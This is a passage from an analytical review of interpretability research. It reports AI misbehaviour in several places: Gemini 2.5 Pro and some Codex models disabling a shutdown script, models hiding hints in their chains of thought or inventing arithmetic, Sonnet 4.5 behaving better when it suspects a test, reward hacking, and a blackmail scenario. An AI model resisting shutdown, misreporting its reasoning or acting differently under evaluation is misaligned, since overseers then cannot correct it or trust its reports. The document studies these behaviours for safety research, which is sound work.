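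- *Selection.* The states must have arisen through a process like evolution, and on their view training qualifies.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world may be a good way for a language model to predict words. A system that captured some physics, for example, could more easily continue a physics textbook. They are replying to the familiar objection that a model has no need to represent anything else because training rewards it only for predicting the next word. Their reply is persuasive about representation, but they don't think it settles whether language models have beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires stable dispositions to act.

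Goldstein and Levinstein find mixed evidence on whether AI systems have goals of their own. Coding agents break a task into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails, which is hard to describe without mentioning goals. But users set those goals, each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones, and slight changes in wording can make a model behave quite differently. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability the most serious threat to the idea that the systems have goals, and they suggest two possible answers. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so each would need its own log. Or a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation, and the log would then contain a goal that the model seldom expresses.

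### Several sets of beliefs for the same facts

Beliefs and desires explain actions only in combination, so an interpreter can often change one and compensate by changing the other. When Claude declines to blackmail Kyle, it may believe that it is in a test and want to pass, or it may believe that Kyle is real and want to spare him. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a conference abstract, raises a more general worry from Quine and Davidson that several incompatible sets of attitudes might satisfy every constraint on a good interpretation. If so, a thought log would reflect the interpreter's choices, and there would be no single correct version.

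Chalmers's preference for Lewis over Davidson offers part of a reply, because two interpretations that predict the same behaviour may differ about what happens inside the system. Researchers could suppress whatever internal state tracks whether Claude is being tested, then see whether Claude becomes more likely to blackmail Kyle. If it does, the first interpretation looks better. But full access to a system doesn't guarantee a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues could inspect and change every part of a tiny XOR network, and they still found more than 45,000 explanations of it.

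According to the abstract, researchers must either find stricter constraints or give up the view that a system's attitudes are whichever ones best make sense of it. A more modest response is to check how much the rival logs differ. If they all record that the system suspects it is being tested, an auditor can rely on that entry without knowing which log is correct.

### Attitudes that only show across situations

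Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that examining a model's internals cannot settle what attitudes it has. They use the distinction between belief and acceptance. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. For example, a lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. In court she will talk and plan as though she believed it, and the difference will appear elsewhere, perhaps when someone asks whether she would lend the client her car. A probe that finds a model treating a sentence as true would probably give the same result whether the model believed the sentence or only accepted it.

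They recommend watching how a model behaves as researchers vary its training, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They cite a precedent from neuroscience, where researchers studying weakly electric fish had applied electrical signals to the whole fish. When the researchers watched fish catching prey, they learned that prey produce much narrower signals, and this led them to a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

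Chalmers could accept most of this, since his interpreter may use a system's outputs and history and may run it under new conditions. The argument is mainly an objection to instruments that read one activation at a time, and Bazzani and Mossing's results support it. They showed the model Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked by a black square, followed by one with the square on a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again, to see whether the square had caused the mistake. Early in training, the verbalizer's texts became better at revealing the square's effect, but then they stopped improving, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much.

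Bazzani and Mossing think that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better verbalizer wouldn't help, and a log of dispositions would have to come from experiments on behaviour. The verbalizer's texts were much better at conveying information that the model already had but could not easily report. Qwen3-8B identified essay writers' native languages more accurately from these texts than from their English essays.

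### Whether everyday psychology is the right vocabulary

Paul and Patricia Churchland have long argued that "belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms that a mature science might drop. The case seems stronger for AI systems because they differ from humans in so many ways. Chalmers agrees that researchers may have to replace these categories with more precise ones, but he doubts that they can do without something like goals and models of the world. A purely computational account could predict what a system will do without explaining why, and would miss generalisations that hold across many systems. He also expects any system with beliefs and desires to act mostly in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, since this is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

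Some findings already fit words like "belief" poorly. Friedman and Duede describe research suggesting that language models track truth along two directions in their activations, one that applies to statements generally and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation. People's beliefs don't obviously divide this way.

Friedman and Duede also discuss Williams's work on whether Claude's plans for rhymes are intentions. When Claude has settled on one word to end a line, another suitable word can still influence how it writes the line. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not human-like ones, because an intention is supposed to settle what one will do. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and leave room for it while they carry out plan A. To decide between these views, researchers would have to rule out Claude's first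 choice partway through the line and see whether it switches smoothly to the second. Reading the activations at the end of one line won't be enough.

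## A model that misdescribes its own arithmetic

Asking a model how it reached an answer takes much less compute than training a natural language autoencoder. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, after tracing how it adds 36 and 59. Claude correctly answered 95, then wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the trace showed Claude using a different one.

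### Two paths to 95

Claude estimated the size of the sum and worked on its last digit in parallel. For the estimate, a component for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92.

The second path ignored the tens. A component for adding a number ending in 9 fed into one for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, which fed into one for sums ending in 5. Claude has apparently memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people do. This path amounts to addition modulo 10, a smaller version of the addition modulo 113 that Nanda and colleagues' network learned.

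Claude needs both paths to get the answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Any estimate from 91 to 99 would have led to the same result. Claude doesn't need to carry, because the estimate already reflects the size of both full numbers.

To trace these steps, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. The replacement has 30 million components, called features, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature that tracks the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, and one that tracks last digits appears as a regular grid. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer 95, dropped the minor contributions, and drew the rest as a graph.

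The graph describes the replacement model, which reproduces Claude imperfectly and doesn't explain its attention, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98, as if it had taken the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the account isn't exact. The experiments are still good evidence that Claude doesn't carry. In column addition the tens depend on the ones, but here the estimate stayed mostly intact when the researchers disrupted the last digits.

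The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in places that don't look like arithmetic. One was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The arithmetic example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

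### Cause, justification or imitation

Claude's account is mostly false as a report of what caused the answer. Claude did combine the 6 with the 9, but the trace contains no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. The account would have been right if those steps had produced the 95, but the interventions are evidence that they didn't.

The model's explanation is flawless as a justification. Anyone who doubts that 36 + 59 is 95 can check the steps, and only an invalid step would make the justification wrong. "How did you get that?" can be a request for this kind of answer. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants to see that the pupil knows a valid method, and has little interest in what happened in the pupil's brain. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish the reason that moved someone from the reason that would justify the act, and the same distinction applies to a sum.

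The account is probably also an imitation. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to explain by simulating the explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a different process, as training adjusted its weights until the answers came out right. Neither process ensures that the explanations match the method. An imitation can still be a sound justification, since the people who wrote the training data mostly justified their sums correctly. But if Claude is imitating, its account should stay the same when its method changes. A model that added by rotating points on a circle would presumably also claim to carry the 1 if it had learned to explain sums from the same texts.

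The difference matters for predicting Claude's mistakes. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85. A bad estimate of size could also produce 85, but it could just as easily produce 105, which a user who believed Claude's account would have no reason to expect.

People also give false accounts of their own reasoning without lying, which psychologists call confabulation. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known example in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, nearly everybody denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often answer such questions from shared theories about what usually influences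 a choice, which is why outsiders guessing at the reasons tend to give the same ones. Claude's account of carrying is also what an outsider would guess. Anthropic makes a similar comparison in a plain-language post on the research, noting that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work.

The comparison has limits. The shoppers could draw on other experiences of choosing clothes, while Claude's training data described additions that others had done. People can also report some of their reasoning quite well. For example, someone who adds on paper can point to the carried 1 because she wrote it down and used it in the next step.

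### When the steps come first

Chain of thought gives a language model something like that sheet of paper. The model writes its steps before the answer, and those steps become part of the input for the next word. If Claude had written out the column addition first, its account of carrying might have been true.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, mention what influences them. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A or a line of metadata that lists A as correct. If a model switches to A when the hint is added, the hint very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of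 these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In one trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, the model invented arithmetic that gave 4 as the result.

Later studies found higher rates, but the figures depend on how researchers measure them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the overall rate was 69.7% according to one automatic judge and 82.6% according to another. The rate also depends on which text researchers check, because many models write a chain of thought and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. The models failed to mention the hint in either place in only 11.8% of cases, but more than half of the final answers didn't mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models acknowledged it in both places 58.8% of the time. When the hint told the model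 it had obtained the answer improperly, they usually acknowledged it only in the chain of thought.

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model without further checks. They call it faithful only if its steps are sound reasoning, the conclusion depends on them, and the steps include all the relevant causes. A chain that omits a decisive hint fails the last condition. Chains of thought also fail the first two. In one example, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the change. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

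They trace the problem partly to how language models are built. A transformer does many things at once, while a text describes one step after another. When asked for the square root of 144, a model might recall the answer, calculate it and match the question to similar problems at the same time, but a short text usually describes only one of these.

This argument complicates their second condition. Barez and colleagues take a written step to be irrelevant if the model gives the same answer without it, as one model did when researchers deleted "144 = 12 × 12". But they also say that when one route fails, another can take over. If so, the deleted step may well have contributed to the original answer, just as a network can use two duplicate nodes and still work when either is removed. They also include the 36 + 59 case in their evidence, although Claude described its method only after answering,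 so the description could not have produced the answer.

They are concerned about how people use these texts. They surveyed 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI. They accept that an unfaithful text can be useful. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases and justify it with textbook medicine. That justification would help a doctor check the diagnosis, but it could also hide a bias or win more trust than it deserves.

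### Reasoning the model cannot do without

The main reply is that the hints in these tests were too easy. A model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing out any reasoning, so the hint need not appear in its chain of thought. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad should be most informative when the model can't do the task without it.

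METR tested this with mathematics problems that the models could not solve and 131 clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decode. In one, an email contains a puzzle about a donkey who bites three inches off a piece of pasta and leaves eight. A second email says that adding 4 to the solution gives "the target answer", so the model has to work out that the pasta was 11 inches long and the answer is 15. METR measured how often each model could decode a clue without writing anything down. Among 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which a model plausibly hid both the decoding steps and the clue.

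METR used a looser standard of faithfulness here than Anthropic had. A chain of thought passed if it acknowledged the clue or showed every major step in decoding it. For the clue "7 + 8 * 2", a model could attribute the multiplication to a dream and still pass if it then calculated 23. Models were unreliable by the stricter standard, which requires them to mention the clue, even when the clues were hard.

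The looser standard makes sense for someone who wants to catch a model doing something it shouldn't. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the first model's chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether that model had really solved the problem. The o3 model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet normally ignored many of the clues, so METR had to prompt the models in a rather unnatural way to use them, which may also have made them more likely to disclose that they had. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

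On METR's account, we should expect to learn little from what Claude says about how it added 36 and 59, because it answered in one word and needed no scratchpad.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short text must omit most of what a network does. They first reproduced the bad results on three small models, where the chain of thought failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases that counted. Then they replaced the whole chain with three dots. In some settings this changed the answer in over half of those cases, so the text had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. They also found that part of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion can affect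 which considerations the model writes down, and these then affect the answer.

This shows that the written steps can be real causes, but it doesn't tell an auditor why the model chose those considerations. Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model could report the hint but often left it out for brevity. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual marks, and a user usually sees only one attempt.

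By autumn 2026 researchers had found that the truth lay between these positions and varied from case to case. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that the written reasoning's influence on the answer depends on the demands of the task and on how developers trained the model. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that the written reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model needed it to reach the answer. Many of the newest commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, so outsiders who try to judge the reasoning's faithfulness are judging the summary instead.

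### Systems that teach

A model that describes its own workings unreliably might still be able to help people understand it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) proposes methods in which a language model actively does this over the course of a conversation. The model keeps track of what the person knows and where she is confused, and adapts its explanations. She in turn comes to understand the model better.

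What needs explaining is now whatever the person doesn't yet understand about the model, and the explanation is right if she understands it better afterwards. "I carried the 1" would fail this test because it teaches her about addition but misleads her about Claude. A teacher might do better by showing her a few sums that Claude gets wrong and asking her to predict the next mistake.

Kim and colleagues concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model. For models that may be deceptive, they think inspecting the internals is often better. They also suggest combining the two by altering a model's internals while questioning it, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers can see. This is still a proposal, and it would be hard to evaluate because the person's replies are part of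 the method, which makes each conversation different and hard to rerun.

A chess experiment gives some idea of what such teaching could achieve, although AlphaZero, the system it used, cannot hold a conversation. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside it for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

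The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves, so they looked for directions along which activations were higher in the continuation it preferred than in weaker ones. To filter out concepts that were useless for teaching, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished one in the relevant positions, trained it on examples of a concept, and checked whether it improved on new examples. This step eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because human games could account for them too well.

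Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. He then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told him what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
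| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was small and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual, though the researchers think players this experienced are less prone to that. A comparison group could have helped to test these possibilities, but the researchers had one only for the artificial student, which learned less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from examples of a concept.

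In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out ahead. The sacrifice would have lost without that weakness. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of the four puzzles to solving two, although the researchers could describe only loosely what the puzzles had in common.

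## A research team that judges explanations by their use in safety work

Schut and colleagues judged the concepts they found in AlphaZero by whether grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying them. During 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, similarly began to judge its work by whether it helped with a task that matters for AI safety. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it changed its approach partly because the autoencoders performed worse than a far simpler tool.

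### A test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the comparison in spring 2025. The task was to tell from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, whether a user wanted help with something harmful. They chose this task because success is easy to measure, because people outside interpretability care about it, and because they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage.

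The simple tool was a linear probe. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. Every activation can contribute to the score, so the finished probe is a list of thousands of weights, too long for anyone to try to read.

A sparse autoencoder first rewrites the activations as a sum of components:

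h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how active that component is. Most components have an activity of zero. The researchers ranked the components by how differently they responded to harmful and harmless prompts, kept the top *k*, and trained a probe only on those. When *k* is 1 or even 20, a person can understand what the detector detects by looking up what each component usually responds to.

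The 4,046 training prompts mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. To make the task harder, the researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts designed to get past a model's safety training. They also made some alarming prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the alarming text contained. Another 3,850 prompts, from different collections, used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the detectors' training.

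The linear probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected it to beat the sparse probe on familiar prompts but lose on unfamiliar ones, because a detector built from a few real concepts should have less room to pick up accidental patterns. A sparse probe using a single autoencoder component could not fit the training prompts. One using about 20 components fitted them well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

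### What the readable components had explained

The linear probe's success shows that the activations contained the information, so the doubts concern the autoencoder's components. Many researchers had hoped that these were the concepts the model itself uses. If they were, a few of them should have picked out harmful intent. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Its performance dropped by less than 0.001 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information.

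Researchers had mostly judged autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations from few components, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

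Average readability can also mislead. Suppose an autoencoder has 100,000 components and rebuilds activations that are lists of 4,000 numbers. If 96,000 of the components each respond to one particular pair of words, they are easy to label. The other 4,000 could be unreadable and do all the rest of the rebuilding, yet 96% of the components would still be readable. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each component's readability by how often it is active.

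The researchers suggest three reasons the autoencoders may have lost. Harmful intent may be a fuzzy idea that no short list of concepts captures, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have lost. The autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly, or missed some. Or their components may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few components does not favor the real ones. The researchers suspect a mixture. An accurate description of the model could still lose this contest, so the result is stronger evidence that the components are not useful than that they are inaccurate. The winning probe also explains very little. By Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation, it shows that the activations carry information about harmful intent, but not whether the model uses that information.

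The autoencoders did help the researchers find a flaw in their training data. One of the components that best separated the two kinds of training prompt responded to question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The researchers cleaned up the data before training the final probes, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results on spotting bad data with simpler tools. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong alternative method.

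Google DeepMind's team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not call them useless. In June 2026 Anthropic was still using them to search a model's transcripts for signs that it was distressed or suspected it was being tested. But even a short transcript could produce thousands to millions of component activations, many of which concerned syntax or wording.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

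The team set out its new standard in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Each project should have a "North Star", a goal that would help the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well if achieved, and a proxy task, which measures progress towards that goal on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in future systems, for example, the proxy task might be to train a model with a secret aim and see whether researchers who don't know the aim can discover it. A proxy task is good if success at it would change the researchers' minds about their progress towards the goal. The team thinks its own 2024 work failed this test, because researchers reduced the autoencoders' reconstruction error without knowing how small it had to be for anything they wanted to do.

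The team also recommends that researchers start with the simplest method that might work, such as reading the chain of thought, changing the prompt or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only when these fail.

The team still welcomes projects driven by curiosity, but thinks they should have a time limit, ideally two weeks, and end in a test that doesn't depend on interpretability's own vocabulary. One group it supervised was using sparse autoencoders to study why models make things up when it came across components that seemed to track whether the model could recall any facts about a person or thing. To check this, the group changed those components, and the model began to invent answers where it would have said it didn't know, or to say it didn't know the answers to simple questions.

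The team dropped full reverse engineering partly because models changed. Recent models show behaviour worth explaining, such as cheating on tasks or acting differently when tested, but they also use long chains of thought and repeated tool calls, which most existing techniques handle badly. The methods also had persistent problems. Networks often compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablation results hard to interpret, and the autoencoders' errors showed no sign of going away. The team's overall impression is that networks combine a long tail of messy rules of thumb with some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour and accounts for the team's successes.

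Google DeepMind wants even ambitious reverse engineering to be judged by what it achieves on tasks. Explanatory faithfulness, the standard met by the account of the addition network, would not be enough. This position applies the usefulness framing to safety researchers and leaves open whether explanations help anyone else, such as a doctor.

### A model that disabled its own shutdown

One of the team's examples looked at first like self-preservation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer terminal, where it had to run a command to get each new problem. The model was warned that if it ran the command again, it would be shut down before it had finished all the problems. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was in the terminal, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

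The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused. It had been told both to finish the mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes put the mathematics first. The researchers predicted that ranking the instructions clearly would stop this. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

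The explanation covered a pattern of behaviour in one test and was meant for researchers who had to decide whether that behaviour was a sign of danger. By the team's standard, it was right because the change it suggested worked, and it would have been wrong if Gemini had kept disabling the script. Chains of thought can be unfaithful, but the team used Gemini's only to form a hypothesis, which it then tested with the new prompt. The test was less decisive than it looks, because a model with a mild preference for staying on would have behaved the same way if the order was firm enough to override that preference.

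The explanation also may not extend to other models. Palisade, a research organisation, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind could not investigate because those models are closed to outsiders. It speculates that models trained for coding may tend to pursue anything that resembles a coding puzzle. If so, the same behaviour has different causes in different models, just as different networks can add numbers using different algorithms.

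### Passing the test without understanding the model

Critics worry that researchers will learn to pass proxy tasks without understanding anything. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely sympathetic review, bases this worry on Goodhart's law, the principle that the harder people optimise a measure, the less it tracks what they care about. Google DeepMind's own example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic deception.

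*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the harsher argument that understanding a model and improving a metric cannot coexist as standards, because the metric crowds out the understanding, and that researchers should commit to one. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says fails both standards because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the text, and the text may invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. The second criticism is well supported, but the method isn't useless, since it helped auditors find a planted motive in tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

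The team's favourite success shows the problem more clearly. When Anthropic ran its usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to zero, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from suspecting a test by subtracting a direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this pair of prompts, although the team would have expected them to help with such an abstract concept.

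Google DeepMind presents this as a case where partial understanding was enough. Under the team's own classification, the work is not interpretability, because the researchers used the model's internals to control it and learned little about how it worked. The team thinks the label doesn't matter, but it matters to anyone asking what counts as an explanation, since a tool can pass a test of usefulness without explaining anything. The test must therefore also require that the audience succeed *because* of something it has learned about the system.

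Defenders reply that proxy tasks can require understanding. Finding a model's secret aim seems to require it, as does predicting the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a deception. They also advise researchers to look regularly for ways to succeed at their proxy without making progress on the real goal, and to replace the proxy when that happens. But in the original version of the secret-aim task, the researchers received a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

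### Discoveries nobody could have planned

Another objection is that basic science pays off in ways no proxy would show. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's statement imagines asking Newton and Darwin, before they had invented their theories, how those theories would change the world, and allowing only plans that would work within ten years. The team concedes that this objection might be right, and its own members disagree about how much undirected research there should be. It argues only that the field already has more than enough, because researchers enjoy that kind of work most. The team intends the two-week limit as a point for deciding whether to continue.

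The statement itself contains some of the best evidence against the limit. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which carried out the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result but not for reaching it. One of its projects began with a vague question about what a model's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then devised measurable tasks. Google DeepMind accepts that they might have made no progress if they had started with the tasks. It attributes the group's success to good judgement and early access to new models, advantages it expects few readers to share.

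Work that succeeds on today's models may also not carry over to later ones. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models, and points out that if they don't, nearly all experimental safety research will have the same problem. The team's argument for urgency depends partly on this expectation, because it particularly values work that could become useful within two to five years.

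*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an early attempt to reverse-engineer language models, had a more ambitious goal. testingthewaters quotes the 2021 paper, which raised the possibility of anticipating safety problems in powerful models that nobody had built yet. A proxy task usually begins with a behaviour that someone has already noticed or thought of, but researchers who understood a model's mechanisms might recognise a danger before it appeared in any test, and this remains the main reason to continue reverse-engineering models.

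The disappointing results may reflect on only one of the two approaches to mechanistic interpretability that Cammarata distinguishes. The first studies a network's own neurons and circuits, and can now use AI agents to run experiments at scale. The second trains another model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to extract supposed features. The contest over harmful requests tested only the second approach. If Cammarata is right that neurons are mostly legible already, which is still disputed, researchers lost heart after testing the wrong tool.

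Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. The team's official position is less pessimistic. It says that full reverse engineering should be one bet among several, and that a complex method would be welcome if it verifiably worked. The pragmatic programme has not taken over the field either. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it.

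### The causal claims a useful result supports

Whether a useful result will hold up elsewhere depends on what kind of causal claim the evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper subtitled "Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise", sort such claims by the three rungs of a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

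| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect under the conditions tested | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
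| Counterfactual | For one request the model complied with, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other requests |

Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next. The linear probe for harmful intent provides only first-rung evidence. The model may use harmful intent to decide how to respond, but the probe's near-perfect score could also come from a different concept, represented in an earlier layer, that affects both the probe and the response. Labels for sparse autoencoder components usually rest on first-rung evidence too, even though people read them as claims about what the model is doing.

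Evidence from the first rung is enough for some purposes. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* described probes that detect when an AI agent is reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. Such a monitor can work even if the signal it reads doesn't help cause the cheating, as long as the two keep occurring together. Someone who wants to stop the cheating by suppressing the signal needs evidence from the second rung.

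The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is on the second rung, but its result still has more than one possible explanation. Subtracting the direction may have removed the model's suspicion and revealed how it would otherwise behave, or the direction may have included some concept related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind raises the second possibility but doubts it. Joshi and colleagues would say that the two explanations belong to the same equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that the available experiments cannot tell apart. For example, if a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no method can separate them. To separate the explanations for Sonnet 4.5, researchers would need cases in which suspicion changed but any tendency to misbehave did not.

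Joshi and colleagues don't reject pragmatic interpretability, but they propose using causal inference to work out when success on a proxy should carry over. They say researchers should state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which changes to the model would reveal it, and which rival explanations those changes cannot rule out. For Gemini's resistance to shutdown, this would mean asking what a second model must have in common with Gemini for the clearer prompt to work on it too.

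### Neurons against trained detectors

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap repeated something like the original contest with neurons in place of autoencoder components. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open models using the passages that most activated each neuron, automated descriptions of it, and its contribution to the output, with no training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

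The trained classifier was again better at detection, but detection with the neurons was harder because it used no examples of what to look for. Not needing examples is an advantage when nobody has labelled any, as with an undiscovered behaviour. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted. Google DeepMind had reached a similar view of sparse autoencoders. It considered them good for discovering the unexpected, but thought a researcher who already knows what to look for does better to build a dataset.

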